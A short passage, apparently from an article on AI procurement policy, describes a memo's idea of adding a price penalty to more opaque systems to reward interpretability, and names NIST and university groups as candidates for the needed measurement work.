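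For example, an agency comparing two $10 million systems might add $2 million to the price of the more opaque one. Its maker would then have a reason to invest in interpretability, and might pay a university laboratory to help. Buyers would first need a reliable way to rank systems, which researchers have not yet developed, according to the memo. NIST and a few university groups would be natural choices for this measurement work, and funding it would add only a handful of researcher-years to the formula.
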